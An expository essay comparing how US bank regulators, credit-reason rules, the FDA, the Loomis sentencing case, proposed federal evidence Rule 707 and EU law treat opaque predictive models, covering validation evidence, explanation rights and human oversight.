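Bank supervisors, medical regulators and judges all deal with opaque models whose developers offer good results but no theory of why the models work. The rules differ in what evidence they require, whether anyone must explain the model, and who is entitled to the explanation.

### Bank supervision

On 17 April 2026, the three US federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and most machine learning, but not generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing.

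The regulators describe three parts of validation. Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions and data, and the developer's own tests. In outcomes analysis, they compare predictions with what happened. They also monitor whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. Reviewers need expertise, independence, and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

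Opacity matters most when assessing a model's conceptual soundness. The regulators accept that evaluating a model's theory is not always practical, and that using interpretability measures or comparing it with other models may work better. A bank can therefore validate gradient-boosted trees without a theory of why borrowers default. But the regulators do not specify which interpretability measures they mean, and feature attributions can look much the same for sound and flawed models. Comparing two models trained on the same approved loans would not show how rejected applicants would have performed.

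A bank that buys a model may never see its code, data or method. The regulators still expect the bank to have the model validated, to learn what it can about the design and training data, and to keep comparing predictions with outcomes. A lender can make that comparison even when the formula behind a credit score is secret.

SR 11-7 told banks to review each model at least once a year, whereas the new guidance lets the timing depend on the model. It also allows a bank to use a model before validating it if the need is urgent, ideally with limits on its use. The new guidance is not binding, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

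In the guidance, the regulators define model risk by its financial consequences and do not ask banks to compare errors between groups, which is a matter for fair lending law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI, which the new guidance does not cover.

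### Reasons for refusing credit

The evidence described in SR 26-2 is for a bank's own managers and its supervisors. Rejected applicants have a separate right to reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A US lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. This duty is binding even when the lender cannot understand its own model, and applicants can sue over violations.

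A lender that denies credit must give the principal reasons, and they must accurately describe factors it actually considered. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. But the official commentary on Regulation B says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, a lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had moved too recently, or why recent movers default more often.

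The commentary suggests two ways to choose reasons when a scoring system assigns points to each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who just passed or the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different main reasons.

| | Payment history | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 15 |
| Average for people who just passed | 30 | 30 |
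| Average for all applicants | 40 | 32 |

The applicant lost more points on debt than on payment history when compared with people who just passed (15 against 10), but more on payment history when compared with all applicants (20 against 17). A lender whose model uses two factors can list both, but one whose model uses 500 has to leave most of them out.

Lenders that use gradient-boosted trees have a harder problem, because the effect of one input depends on the others and there are no separate points to compare. Under the commentary, lenders may use other methods if the results are substantially similar to those of the first two, but for these models there is no agreed result to match. Lenders can use Shapley values to rank the reasons, but the ranking may change when they retrain the model. An auditor with query access can check that a stated reason affected the score but can't determine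 from queries which reasons are the principal ones, because that depends on the comparison the lender chose.

### Medical devices

In US medicine, an explanation can determine whether regulators examine a model at all. Under a 2016 federal law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. Among them, it must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The exemption gives developers a reason to make software readable, but accepting a post hoc explanation as meeting the review condition would be risky, because a plausible but inaccurate explanation could exempt an opaque model from tests that might have exposed its faults.

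If the software is a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies mainly on evidence of performance. Most developers of AI devices seek clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They usually do this without a randomised trial like the Swedish one, so clearance is often evidence that a device is accurate rather than that it improves outcomes for patients.

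In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers test AI devices on data kept separate from the training data, report the uncertainty of the results, and give results for relevant subgroups, such as patients of different ages, sexes and races. It also recommended telling users what a model's inputs and outputs are, how well it performs and where it may fail. A developer can give users this information without explaining any individual prediction.

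Subgroup results are imprecise when the subgroup is small. For example, a test set for a mammography model might contain 300 cancers, 18 of them in women from one minority. If the model finds 16 of those 18, its measured sensitivity for the group is 89%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 99%. Reporting this result follows the FDA's recommendation but doesn't show whether the model works well for these women.

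Under final FDA guidance from December 2024, a developer can also seek authorisation for future updates by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes each intended change, how the developer will test it, what result it must achieve, and its likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application.

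Such a plan sets the criteria before anyone sees the results, as a good audit should. But the developer runs the tests, and a plan could let it retrain a mammography model every year without anyone repeating the trial that showed the original version helped.

### A secret score at sentencing

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which concerned the use of COMPAS, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin asked for much less evidence than the FDA does. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge cited his COMPAS score, among other factors, when ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences with six years of confinement in total.

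Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the score without knowing how COMPAS weighed the factors. He relied on a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had used a report that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin court replied that Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times the police had arrested him, and he could have challenged any wrong answers.

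This protects defendants against wrong inputs but not against a wrong formula. The Dutch OxRec software had an error in a weight, so a person could have confirmed every answer and still received the wrong risk category.

The court also considered outside evidence about accuracy. A New York study had found COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison service found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, but a later study found that the general score met the conventional standard and the violence score did not. Nobody had completed a validation study in Wisconsin. The court said it was in no position to judge this research. It allowed courts to use the score without a local study, but required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to warn the judge that no such study existed.

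The report must also include warnings that the developer keeps the weights secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority defendants as high risk, and that the developer did not design it for sentencing. A judge can learn from these warnings that the evidence is incomplete, but not whether to trust the score more or less for a particular defendant.

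The court also limited how the score may be used. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply, because a judge who decides that supervision would be unsafe has largely decided on prison. In this case, the sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

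Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the test for expert evidence at trial. The court did not consider this argument because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

### Machine output at trial

In US federal trials, Rule 702 requires the judge to check that an expert's testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. If the expert relies on a model, the judge can examine the model too. But a party might instead call the technician who ran the software, or submit the printout alone. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, says that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such evidence. Its proposed Rule 707 would hold machine output offered without an expert to the same standard. The law firm Proskauer gives the example of an AI system's diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that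 a doctor missed a disease.

The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) feared that the rule would backfire by encouraging parties to introduce unreliable evidence.

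Other critics thought the rule covered too much or too little. Proskauer reports that the American Association for Justice worried that "machine-generated" would include location data and surveillance footage that courts already admit routinely. Others pointed out that the rule would not help when a party denies having used AI. Some also complained that only wealthy parties could afford experts to analyse complex systems.

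The Department of Justice thought the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could already deal with it. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from AI that analyses the contents to find patterns or infer relationships.

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. Members preferred a revised draft that refers to artificial intelligence instead of machines and requires advance notice to the other side. The draft would also require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

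Under the draft's explanatory note, a judge should usually find a system's method unreliable if nobody can explain how it reached its result. A party can overcome this if an expert shows how the developers trained the system and the party proves, for example with validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. The judge would also consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone had tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party could get access to it.

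This order of preference seems sensible. It deals with opacity through testing and makes secrecy a disadvantage to the party relying on the model. If a developer refused access to independent evaluators, its customers' evidence would be harder to admit.

The committee returned to the draft at a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, where invited experts struggled to separate AI output from ordinary uses of software (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). The draft definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions for objectives set by people, which could include a two-input formula on a laptop. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported in early November that officials were moving towards shelving the project. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying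 that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (quoted in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

Proposed Rule 707 would not help defendants like Loomis, because most federal evidence rules do not apply to sentencing or bail, where courts mainly use risk scores.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness and some predictions of reoffending. AI in medical devices can also be high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment under existing safety law. Developers will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and achieve appropriate accuracy. They will also have to give the organisations that use the system enough information to interpret its output, and design it so that people can oversee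 and override it.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. The Act does not ban opaque models from high-risk uses. For credit scoring, developers can assess their own compliance, so the first check will often be internal.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation differs from the information for users, which describes the system in general.

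People in the EU already have a similar right under data protection law when a decision about them is fully automated. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what this right requires (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

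The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce by querying its model, even if the model is opaque. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. There was no such procedure in Loomis, and the weights stayed secret from the Wisconsin judges as well as from the defendant.

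### Where the law asks for more than the methods can supply

The table compares what each set of rules requires. Only some require evidence that a model works, and most of those that give individuals an explanation do not require accuracy tests.

| Rules | Evidence that the model works | Explanation and recipient |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Design review, outcomes and monitoring; not binding | Understanding of the model, for the bank |
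| Regulation B | Not part of the duty to give reasons | Principal reasons, for the rejected applicant |
| FDA device review | Performance tests, with subgroup results recommended | Description of the device, for regulator and users |
| *Loomis* | None required, only warnings about gaps | Score and answers but not the formula, for judge and defendant |
| Draft Rule 707 | Proof of reliability | Usually an expert's account, for the judge |
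| EU AI Act | Accuracy, data checks and logs | Information for users, and main elements of the decision for the person affected |
| C-203/22 | Not part of the right | Principles actually applied, for the person scored |

Lawmakers want individual explanations to be both short and accurate, but a short explanation of a complex model leaves out most of the model. The EU court's suggestion also lets companies choose the counterfactuals that suit them. A regulator could make this harder by setting the procedure for choosing counterfactuals and checking a sample of explanations against the model.

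Developers also cannot meet some of the AI Act's data requirements. They must use data that are sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Lenders have no repayment data for rejected applicants, and conviction records leave out an unknown number of offences. Developers could document these gaps and estimate how much they matter, but an auditor could not confirm the estimates from the same records.

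The requirement for human oversight assumes that people will overrule a model when it is wrong, although the less experienced dermatologists in the skin cancer experiment tended to defer to the model. A developer can supply instructions and a button to override the score, but only a study of probation officers or loan staff could show whether they would use the button at the right moments.

The rules also set no numerical threshold for how much evidence is enough. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, the draft note to Rule 707 mentions a low rate of error, and SR 26-2 lets each bank set its own limits. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a missed cancer and a missed loan payment do different amounts of harm. But without a threshold, nobody can calculate how many cases a test needs or say who should bear the burden of proof when there are too few data.
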